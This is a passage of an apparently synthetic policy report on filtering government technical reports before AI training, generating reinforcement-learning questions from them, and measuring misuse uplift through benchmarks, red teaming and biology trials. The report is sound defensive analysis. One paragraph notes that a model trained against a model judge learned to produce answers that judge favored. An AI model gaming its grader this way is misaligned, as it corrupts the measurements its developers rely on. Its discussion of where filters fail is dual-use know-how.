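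The mistakes are also hard to identify. When one program marked a description of a country's air defences as classified but the archive listed it as unclassified, Bass and colleagues sided with the program. They may be right, but their main evidence was that similar information appeared in a later leak, which doesn't show how an official should have marked this document.

Every document in a public collection is supposed to be unclassified already, so software that predicts whether a document is classified has little to predict. It could still help find restricted reports that someone filed as public by mistake. If a report closely resembles restricted ones, its release form is worth checking, regardless of the marking on its cover.

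### The errors in a million reports

Suppose 1,000 of the public works agency's million reports are of concern, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That would be a very good result by the standards of the studies above.

The filter catches 950 reports of concern and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless reports, or 9,990. Fewer than one in eleven of the 10,940 flagged reports is therefore of concern. If a specialist needs 20 minutes for each flagged report, the review takes about 3,650 hours, or roughly two years for one person.

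Most of the flagged reports are harmless because harmless reports outnumber the others by 999 to 1. Published accuracy figures usually don't show this effect, since researchers tend to test on sets with similar numbers of each kind. Just over half of the cables in Zainab and colleagues' test were sensitive. Their figures imply that the best model wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless cables. With the same error rates on the agency's collection, it would flag about 81,000 reports, of which 867 would be of concern, and reviewing them all would take some 27,000 hours.

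The table below shows what might happen if the agency moved its own filter's threshold. The middle row is the case above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Of concern, caught | Of concern, missed | Harmless, flagged | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 600 |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 3,650 |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 16,980 |

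Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 150 more reports of concern, at about 20 hours of review each. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds another 40, at more than 330 hours each. How much review is justified depends on the subject, but 330 hours is well worth spending to find a report that might help someone cause mass casualties.

Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when ten of every eleven reports they read are harmless. If they wrongly clear 10% of the 950 that the filter caught, another 95 reports get through, nearly twice as many as the filter missed. A second reader for doubtful cases may therefore do more good than a better filter.

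The agency also wouldn't know that the filter had missed 50 reports, because checking the flagged reports measures only precision. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their classifier had flagged and found the right kind of material, but they couldn't learn from those samples what it had missed. To find the misses, someone would have to read reports that the filter cleared, and only about one in 20,000 of those is of concern. If reviewers spent 1,000 hours reading 3,000 cleared reports at random and found nothing, the usual statistical rule would let them be 95% confident that fewer than one cleared report in 1,000 was of concern, but the filter could still have missed almost 1,000 reports.

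The agency would do better to concentrate on reports that scored just below the threshold and on subjects where specialists expect trouble. It could also add some reports it already knows to be of concern and count how many the filter finds. This test is fair only if the added reports are as varied as the reports of concern already in the collection.

Correctly deciding to exclude a report also does no good if the report ends up in the training data anyway. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which one of Anthropic's own models pointed out that a data-exclusion mechanism the company relies on had failed repeatedly. Anthropic published the criticism. An agency can guard against such failures by comparing the digital fingerprints of excluded documents with those of the files the developer used.

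### The science that filters remove by mistake

If the agency skipped human review and dropped everything the filter flagged, it would lose 9,990 harmless reports, about 1% of the collection. These reports would cluster in fields close to the subject of concern, because hazardous and harmless research often involve the same words and ideas.

A filter built to find hazardous biology might wrongly flag half of the 3,000 reports on mould in bridge timbers and still have an error rate of 1% across the whole collection. A model trained without the flagged reports might give worse advice about wooden bridges, and a general science test probably wouldn't reveal it. The agency should therefore count false alarms separately for each subject.

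*Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could serve censorship, points out that anyone who filters public data also influences other models trained on them, without those models' developers knowing. A government that publishes a cleaned scientific collection has this influence. Its filter might remove hazardous reports this year and politically awkward ones under a later administration, and an outside developer would have trouble telling the difference.

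Publishing the full list of removed reports would expose such abuse, but it would also point readers to the most sensitive ones. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed. An agency could instead publish the share removed in each broad subject, let outside auditors with suitable clearance see the list, and let researchers ask for a removal to be reviewed. It could also keep harmless reports in doubtful fields available to vetted users, since a report unsuitable for training an open model may be suitable for a laboratory's own model.

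### Why misses may matter more in a specialist collection

O'Brien and colleagues' main training stage used about 410 million documents, so one missed paper has little influence. A developer who trains on a million agency reports is more likely to repeat them several times and give them extra weight, because the developer wants the model to learn their contents. If the developer also generates three questions from each report, the 50 missed reports produce 150 questions, and the model trains on those directly.

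Reports that a filter misses in a specialist collection are also more likely than missed web pages to hold details that appear nowhere else. Facts in web text usually appear in many places, so a model that learns one from a missed page could probably have learned it elsewhere. A test report from 1958 may be the only source for its measurements.

A filter is more likely to remove a fact completely from a specialist collection than from the web, but the outcome is worse when it fails. If a fact has 10,000 copies on the web, a filter that catches 95% of them still leaves 500, which may be enough for a model to learn it. If the fact appears in only one report, catching that report removes it from the training data.

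It is still uncertain how few missed documents could give a model a dangerous ability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, warn that larger models learn from fewer examples, so even small amounts of mislabelled content could be enough. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made a good filter much less effective. A stricter threshold helped to compensate, but somewhat reduced what else the model learned. *DETER* (2026), which combined filtering with another way of suppressing medical knowledge, did not test how missed documents affect the result.

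In experiments so far, on models of up to a few billion parameters, filtering has worked better as models get larger. Rathi and Radford worry that the trend could reverse in much larger models if they can learn an ability from the few samples that get past a filter. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in these experiments, so an agency shouldn't assume that the trend continues.

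An agency also has less control than the researchers did. O'Brien, Chen, Maiwald and their colleagues all trained their models from scratch, so their filters covered all the training data. A developer working with an agency would normally start from an existing model already trained on much of the web, so filtering the agency's reports limits only what those reports add.

### What a filter of single documents cannot see

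In the pump example, a filter screening for the secret efficiency would clear both reports, because neither states it. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because thousands of other reports on pumps resemble the secret at least as closely as these two do.

Some filters can't even combine facts within a document. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scores long documents in pieces and flags a document if any piece scores too high, so it misses sensitive information that two harmless pieces reveal only together. The best model in Zainab and colleagues' study read no more than 256 tokens of each cable, fewer than a typical sensitive cable contains.

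Bass and colleagues describe the general problem with a simple inequality. One might expect a document's classification level to equal the highest level of any of its paragraphs. But combined paragraphs can reveal more than any of them does alone, so the highest level is only a minimum:

level of document ≥ highest level of any paragraph

The same is true of a collection and its documents. A filter that scores documents one by one can estimate the right-hand side of the inequality, but not how much higher the left-hand side should be.

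A model can also learn something unwanted from data that passed a filter. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested this with image generators. One model still produced unsafe images about 17% of the time after training on a set from which a filter had removed every image it recognised as unsafe. The filter may have missed some unsafe images, but the researchers concluded that its mistakes did not explain the result. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, it is still an open question how much harmless data a language model would need to develop a dangerous ability.

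A developer could have a current model read related reports together, such as twenty about the same bridge, and look for anything the reports reveal only in combination. The developer would still need to group the right reports, and specialists would need to list the facts to look for.

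## Generating questions from reports and training on them

Filtering determines which reports reach a developer, but what a model gains from them also depends on how the developer trains on them. A developer can generate questions from the reports and use reinforcement learning (RL) to reward the model for using what they contain. Researchers have published a good deal of work applying this technique to ordinary science, which gives a fair idea of what it can do, although they didn't set out to measure misuse.

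### From a document to a reward

Textbooks are the easiest source of questions because they already contain exercises and worked solutions. *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) used a model to extract these and found usable ones in more than 60% of the mathematics passages but in far fewer passages on other subjects. Technical reports rarely contain exercises, so a developer using the public works agency's collection would need a model to write the questions. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that writes questions from raw documents. Each question makes sense without the document and comes with a reference answer and a list of marking criteria. A developer can also turn each entry in a database into a question.

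In *PaperSearchQA* (2026), researchers from Stanford and two other institutions made answers easy to check by using only questions whose answer is a single name or term. They excluded yes-or-no questions, which a model could guess, and listed synonyms so that the program wouldn't reject a correct answer that was worded differently. "How many years did paint A last by the sea?" would suit this approach, but "Was paint A a good choice?" would not.

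Suppose a model attempts the paint comparison eight times during RL and gets it right twice. Those two attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. Training then makes the two above-average attempts, including their reasoning, more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and with the most common methods the model learns nothing from them.

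A question is useful only to a model that sometimes gets it right. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a survey of more than 150 studies and reports, conclude that a question's difficulty can't be stated without naming the model that attempts it. This is a problem for an agency, because this year's model might learn a lot from questions that last year's model learned nothing from.

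Answer keys can also be incomplete or wrong. A question written from one paper may have a second correct answer in another paper that the question-writing model never saw. *PaperSearchQA* acknowledges this, though its expert reviewers found such cases rare. Old scanned reports would probably be a bigger problem, since a misread digit becomes a wrong answer that training rewards the model for repeating.

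### Results in ordinary science

Fan and colleagues called their textbook questions TextbookReasoning. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set, Dr. SCI. Researchers at the non-profit FutureHouse used RL to produce a chemistry model, ether0 (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*).

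| Project | Source of the questions | Number | Training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextbookReasoning | About 12,800 university textbooks | 651,840 | Fine-tuning only | Models trained on a larger mix that includes it beat their official versions on average |
| Dr. SCI | Existing open question sets | 1,006,701 | Fine-tuning, then RL | A small model rose from 36.7% to 63.2% on a graduate-level science test |
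| PaperSearchQA | A sample of biomedical abstracts | 59,907 | RL, with a search tool | 51.0% correct, against 36.5% for the same model with ordinary search |
| ether0 | Mostly chemistry databases | 640,730 | Fine-tuning and RL in turn | Beat general models and human experts at designing molecules |

TextbookReasoning shows that developers can extract questions on a large scale, but it isn't evidence about RL, because Fan and colleagues only fine-tuned their models on worked solutions. The benefit also seems to depend on the test. Chen, Lin and colleagues switched off written reasoning and compared one of the smaller models trained on the larger mix with its official version. Their model averaged 29.3 over five tests, and the official version averaged 29.2.

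In the Dr. SCI project, most of the improvement came before RL. In one comparison, fine-tuning on answers written by other models raised the score on the graduate-level test from about 37% to 59%, and RL then added 3.3 points. On a harder version without multiple-choice options, fine-tuning raised the score from about 6% to 26%, and RL added 6.5 points. Without fine-tuning, RL added only 4.4 points on the first test and 1.8 on the second. An agency that reviewed questions only when a developer planned to use RL would therefore miss their use in fine-tuning, which helped most here.

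In PaperSearchQA, the model searches a collection of 16 million abstracts, but the questions come from a much smaller sample, and each can be answered from a single abstract. PaperSearchQA estimates that producing the questions cost about $600, including experiments, or roughly one cent per question. At that rate, the 600,000 questions in the running example would cost about $6,000. The real cost would be higher because engineering reports are much longer than abstracts, but it clearly wouldn't stop a company from writing its own questions if an agency withheld a ready-made set.

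After RL, the PaperSearchQA models usually picked out keywords, searched, and answered from what they found. This is a general skill in finding and using documents, and questions about bridges might well teach it nearly as effectively as questions about medicine. The improvement from 36.5% to 51.0% therefore doesn't show how much the model learned from the particular abstracts behind the questions.

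The ether0 results are impressive but narrow. The model needed much less data than comparable specialised models and did best on tasks that require a new molecule, but it was only competitive with general models on multiple-choice questions. Training also removed the original model's ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation, and Narayanan and colleagues doubted that ether0 would do well in areas of chemistry it hadn't been trained on.

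Developers can also use generated questions in pretraining. *Graduate-Level Science Reasoning Data with NeMo Data Designer*, by NVIDIA's Corneil and Tramel, describes millions of questions inspired by passages from the web. A model answered them without seeing the passages, which supplied topics but no reference answers. Replacing 8% of the training mix with these questions and answers raised the score on a broad knowledge test from 43.4% to 45.8% and also improved results in mathematics and programming. Training on science questions can therefore improve general reasoning as well as knowledge of the subject.

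Developers also reuse questions from one dataset in another. Fan and colleagues extracted questions from books collected from the web to make TextbookReasoning, then combined it with other datasets to make MegaScience. Chen, Lin and colleagues drew on MegaScience for Dr. SCI. If a publisher withdrew one of those books, the developers of Dr. SCI might never find out, or know which questions to delete. *PaperSearchQA* avoids this problem by storing an identifier for the source paper with every question. An agency could require the same in any agreement to share its collection, at almost no cost.

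### Government records in RL

At least two 2026 projects have trained models with RL on US government records, though neither generated questions from them.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plausible summaries of National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grants from their titles. A second model learned to tell real summaries from generated ones, and the first was rewarded for fooling it. People who had biomedical PhDs or were studying for them then saw a real and a generated summary side by side and tried to pick out the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for summaries the model wrote before this training. Guessing would give 50%.

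This test measures how closely the text resembles a real grant summary, not whether the science is good. The writing model was given only a title, so any preliminary findings in its summaries were invented. Even before training, its summaries fooled the experts more often than those of three much stronger commercial models, which did so 21% to 37% of the time. Greater knowledge of biology is unlikely to explain the difference. The human result is also uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

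*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write research proposals from the titles of 4,414 National Science Foundation (NSF) awards in computing, engineering and mathematics, with another model scoring the proposals for novelty, feasibility and relevance. The trained models covered a 28% wider range of research directions, and their proposals scored up to 32 percentage points higher on predicted impact. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the predictions are untested.

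Both projects used short public descriptions of research, which contain much less technical detail than full reports. No public project seems to have generated questions from federal technical reports, such as those held by OSTI, DTIC or NASA, and used RL to train a model on those questions. A company or laboratory could have done so privately. The Energy Department is inviting outsiders to contribute RL tasks for its open models, so a public example may appear fairly soon.

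Bou and colleagues' method uses the documents themselves as the standard that the model has to match, so screeners have no questions or answer keys to review. An agency that checks only generated questions would miss this kind of training, so it should ask developers how they intend to use the text.

### Whether RL adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

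pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of two bridge-design problems on 2% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first on 60% of attempts but can no longer solve the second.

| | Success with one attempt | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL, either problem | 2% | 87% |
| After RL, first problem | 60% | Almost 100% |
| After RL, second problem | 0% | 0% |
| After RL, average | 30% | 50% |

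The trained model is fifteen times better if it gets one attempt, but the original is well ahead if both get a hundred.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with RL did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers also read the original model's working on 25 mathematics problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses didn't explain the results. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas training on a stronger model's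 answers can add new ones.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts, doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 attempts is almost 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise the score, but it can crowd out rarer solutions to other problems. In the paper's experiment, first-attempt success rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

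They also found that during ordinary RL the model became able to solve some problems the original had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained it only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so that it learned only from its mistakes, it beat the original on difficult tests when both had 256 attempts per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees that ordinary RL can erase rare but useful solutions, and recommends treating preserving old solutions and discovering new ones as separate goals.

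Other replies concern combinations of skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned simple functions one at a time. RL then taught them to apply one function to the result of another, which they hadn't practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) similarly joined existing problems in pairs. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the pairs solved 74% of problems joined in threes, compared with 46% after RL on the separate problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that such combinations are new abilities. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the developers of the ProRL method also say that much longer training can solve problems the original model couldn't, even with extensive sampling.

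Some 2026 evidence still supports Yue and colleagues. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 basic skills in models that operate a computer through typed commands. Skills that were rare before RL stayed rare afterwards, and the improvement seemed to come from choosing and combining familiar ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic.

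Qu's explanation accounts for most of these results. If a model occasionally produces a complete solution, RL can make it reliable. If the model can do every step but never completes the whole solution, RL may have nothing to reward until the developer adds some worked examples. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first. Qu tested this only on three small models with artificial tasks, but it seems right that what RL adds depends on the model it starts from. However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that some problems stay unlearned even when correct attempts earn rewards.

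The dispute matters less for misuse than it might appear. A person who can't recognise a correct answer gains little from a model that is right on 2% of its attempts, because they can't tell which answers to trust. Raising the rate to 60% could help them a lot, even if RL added no new ability in Yue and colleagues' sense. An expert who can check answers gains much less from greater reliability, but might gain from a new combination of skills.

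Most of these experiments also used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, on problems in mathematics and programming. They are better evidence of how RL works than of its limits in the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

### The argument that such training raises uplift

Reading a report that describes a calculation doesn't make a person good at calculating, and the same seems true of models, but a model can learn the skill by practising on problems with known answers. Bou and colleagues tested this with four-digit multiplication. A model fine-tuned to reproduce correct answers, without any working, got 0.5% of new problems right, while one that practised with a learned judge that had only the reference answers got 95% right.

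The method isn't always better than fine-tuning on the answers, though. On a chemistry task of converting one notation into another, fine-tuning on the answers reached 94.5%, compared with 81.6% for the best version of the method. Practice seems to help most when a problem takes several steps. Many questions generated from a collection of reports would take several steps, but many others would only require looking up a number.

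Reports can also supply answers that are hard to obtain elsewhere. Checking a model's prediction of how long a paint will last by the sea could mean waiting fourteen years, but an old test report may contain the result. A reliable check can matter a lot in training. When Chen, Lin and colleagues used RL with answers that a program could verify, their model's score on the graduate-level test rose from 47.5% to 52.4%. When another model simply judged open-ended answers right or wrong, the score fell to 42.7%, probably because the trained model had learned to produce answers the judge favored. A detailed marking scheme mostly fixed this.

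This is a good reason to think a collection of reports is worth more to a developer than the same amount of ordinary text. But NVIDIA's questions and Bou and colleagues' method show that the training doesn't always require answer keys, so withholding the keys would not reliably prevent it.

Questions that require several documents are the most worrying. Neither pump report states the pump's efficiency, but training on a question that requires both would reward the model for working it out. If the developer stored the answer, the question set would also contain the sensitive fact in plain text. Composition-RL shows that practice on joined problems can carry over to longer combinations, but it joined problems rather than documents, and PaperSearchQA deliberately avoided questions that needed more than one source. Joining documents could plausibly have a similar effect, though neither paper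 shows this. An agency should still review such questions most closely.

### The argument that it adds little

The reports are already public, and a model may already have been trained on them. The PaperSearchQA researchers thought their biomedical abstracts were probably in the models' pretraining data, and Corneil and Tramel expected the same of the web passages they used. If a model has already been trained on the reports, questions generated from them add no new facts.

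But a model that has seen a fact in training often can't use it. Without search, the larger PaperSearchQA model answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, even though each answer was in a public abstract. A search tool helps the model answer more of them at no risk to the agency, so the uplift from the questions is only what they add to an equally good model with a search engine. As with filtering, that is probably close to nothing unless a beginner would struggle to find or understand the report.

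Narrow gains, like those of ether0, are reassuring when the training subject is harmless. A model trained on questions about bridge paint may become very good at that subject without becoming more dangerous. Narrow gains are less reassuring when the subject is sensitive, but leaving questions on it out of training should then remove much of the benefit to a malicious user, with little loss to other users.

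If the gains are broad, leaving out one subject achieves much less, because questions about paint and pumps would also improve the model's reasoning about that subject. In that case, the sensitive reports aren't the main cause of the risk, because developers can get the same general improvement from textbooks, mathematics or code, and already do. The small Dr. SCI model scored 63.2% on the graduate-level test without any agency's help, ahead of the 50.0% that its developers list for GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024. An agency would barely slow such improvement by refusing to share reports on bridges.

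The results so far include both kinds of gain, so the sensible policy is somewhere between the two cases. It is worth keeping questions on a few sensitive subjects out of training, since this takes little effort and might work, but it is not worth excluding harmless collections just because they might improve general reasoning.

Practical skill is a further obstacle for anyone planning harm. A written question can test whether a model knows the right temperature for a coating, but not whether a person can apply the coating evenly on a windy day. Reports often omit such details because the writer assumed readers knew them, and a question-writing model can't recover knowledge that nobody recorded. But old maintenance reports contain plenty of scattered advice on what went wrong and how someone fixed it, which the model could collect. The need for practical skill is therefore a strong obstacle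 in manual work that takes practice and a much weaker one in work done entirely on a computer.

### What researchers have measured

The argument that this training raises misuse risks depends on several steps, and the evidence gets thinner as it goes on.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model can cheaply write checkable questions from scientific documents | Measured for biomedical abstracts |
| Training on such questions improves answers to similar ones | Measured several times, mostly on small models |
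| The trained model does better than the same model with ordinary search | Measured in PaperSearchQA, for questions with one-term answers |
| Questions that join documents teach a model to combine them | Extrapolated from joined problems |
| Old technical reports give similar results | Extrapolated from textbooks, abstracts and databases |
| The leading models of late 2026 gain as much as small ones | Extrapolated, and they may gain less because they start from a higher level |
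| Better answers help a person to cause serious harm | Not measured in any of these projects |

None of the projects described here measured misuse uplift. Chen, Lin and colleagues come closest to discussing it in their impact statement. They mention that people might misuse a stronger model to produce convincing but false scientific explanations, and note that their data come only from public sources. They foresee no ethical risks beyond those of other reasoning models. That is probably right for a million general science questions, but the use of public sources doesn't establish it, because the questions and the trained model are new.

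Higher scores aren't a good substitute for measuring uplift. Li and colleagues warn that a result can improve because the model has gained ability, because it has become more efficient, or only because the measurement method has changed. A model might also gain ten points on questions that a search engine answers just as well.

A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included the generated questions. Beginners would attempt a harmless task, such as diagnosing a fault in an old pump from incomplete records. Two groups would each use one of the models and a search engine, and a third would use only the search engine. Comparing the first two groups would show what the questions added, and comparing them with the third would show whether either model was much help. The Energy Department is well placed to run this test before it releases an open model,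 because it chooses which contributed tasks go into the training.

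## Testing the trained model and setting the terms of access

Even after an agency has traced every report's release, filtered the collection and reviewed the generated questions, it doesn't know what the trained model can do. These steps don't cover the model's earlier training or what its users can search for, and the model may infer facts that no report states. Someone therefore has to test the model, preferably before deciding who may use it.

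### Three kinds of test

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that a developer can cheaply rerun on every new version of a model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale AI built with the Commerce Department's AI centre. Experts chose its 600 questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. About 30 leading models averaged roughly 50%, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

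Scale wants DualChem to help measure uplift, but measuring uplift would also require knowing how a beginner with only a search engine scores on the same questions. A benchmark can underestimate what a model knows if the model refuses to answer. Anyone who downloads open weights can train the model to stop refusing, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

In expert probing, often called red teaming, specialists question a model freely and follow up on anything odd. They can find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, and they can tell a useful answer from one that only sounds useful. But the results depend on who did the probing and for how long, and a different team may not be able to repeat them. Specialists also know what to ask, so they may get help that a beginner would not.

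A randomised trial measures uplift most directly. Researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a model and compare how many succeed. Such trials are expensive, and they are slow enough that newer models have often replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear. For ethical reasons, the tasks also have to be harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

Methods for measuring uplift are still developing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Commerce Department's AI centre, published a draft guide in November 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the government's new term for advanced AI.)

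### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

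This result is reassuring, but the evidence is weak. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial therefore makes a very large effect from those models unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

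The trial also showed that benchmarks are poor predictors of practical help. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The results are very different for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models did much better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet group, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This matters for technical reports because much of what a model could do with them, such as calculating,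 comparing and planning, is also computer work. But causing harm takes much more than answering a set of questions accurately.

A common explanation for the laboratory result is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds another reason, that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard. Both articles come from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, but the finding about wrong advice doesn't depend on SecureBio's wider argument. If bad advice held the participants back, the 2025 trial is weaker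 evidence about the models of December 2026. Only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to more successes.

Newer trials are larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that compared an unreleased model with internet access across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts, divided into three groups. Few agencies could recruit on that scale for every model they help to train.

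Developers also publish their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length from the card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which covers three biology tests that don't involve beginners. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that seven academics haven't yet published. In another, it develops new computational methods, and in the third, it carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project using harmless organisms. These tests make sense because a model that can do most of a project itself may help a beginner in ways that a question-and-answer trial would miss. However, a simulation leaves out problems that occur in a real laboratory, such as spills and contaminated samples.

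OpenAI has also tested its models on routine laboratory work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described where its models still fall short.

### The same model before and after

None of these tests shows what a particular collection contributed. A model might do well on all of them because of its earlier training, even if the agency's reports added nothing.

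The simplest way to find out how training on the collection changes a model is to test the model before and after. Both versions have the same earlier training, so a real difference in their scores must come from the new training. The tester should give both versions the same instructions, number of attempts and search tool.

Suppose the public works agency writes 400 harmless questions about pumps, coatings and bridges, and keeps them out of the training. The model answers 240 correctly before training (60%) and 264 afterwards (66%). If the agency treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

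√(0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 400) ≈ 0.034

The gain of 6 percentage points is about 1.8 times the standard error of 3.4 points. Researchers usually want a ratio of about 2 before they call a difference real, so this test is too small to show whether the gain is real. The true effect could plausibly range from a slight loss to a gain of almost 13 points. The agency would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 6 points.

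The agency can learn more from the same 400 questions by comparing the answers question by question. Suppose 40 answers changed from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. The net gain is 24 answers, with a standard error of √(40 + 16), or about 7.5, so the gain is 3.2 standard errors and almost certainly real. If 100 answers had improved and 76 had got worse, the net gain would still be 24, but that is only 1.8 standard errors. The totals are 60% and 66% in both cases, so a developer who publishes only the totals leaves out information that might show whether the gain is real.

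Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. If the agency wrote ten questions from each of 40 reports, a model that understood one report would probably get most of its ten questions right, so the 400 questions would provide less evidence than 400 independent ones. As ExecutiveGov explains, NIST's statistical guidance on a related problem distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, and the two may need different calculations. Here the agency wants to know the model's accuracy on similar questions in general.

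Even a real gain could come mostly from practice at answering technical questions, not from the content of the reports. To check this, the developer could train a third version on the same number of questions from ordinary textbooks. If that version also gained 6 points, withholding the agency's reports would achieve very little. If only the version trained on the reports improved, and most of the improvement was on one sensitive subject, the agency would know which questions to remove.

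Measuring the same difference with people would be much harder. Suppose 20% of beginners can repair an old pump with the original model and 25% with the trained one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, or more than 2,000 in total, about 14 times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial is therefore a sensible way to test whether a model is dangerous overall, but a poor way to measure what one collection added. It seems better to run the before-and-after test on every model, and to use experts and trials where that test or the subject raises concern.

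An open model also needs to be tested after fine-tuning, because other people will retrain it. Testing only the version planned for release would not show what retraining could add. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to find out how capable they could become in biology and hacking, and then released the original versions.

### What the government tests

The Commerce Department's centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in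 May 2026. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

The public sees only some of this work. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) on 30 June, the senator cited reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre evidently didn't stop publishing altogether, because NIST lists later work on Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

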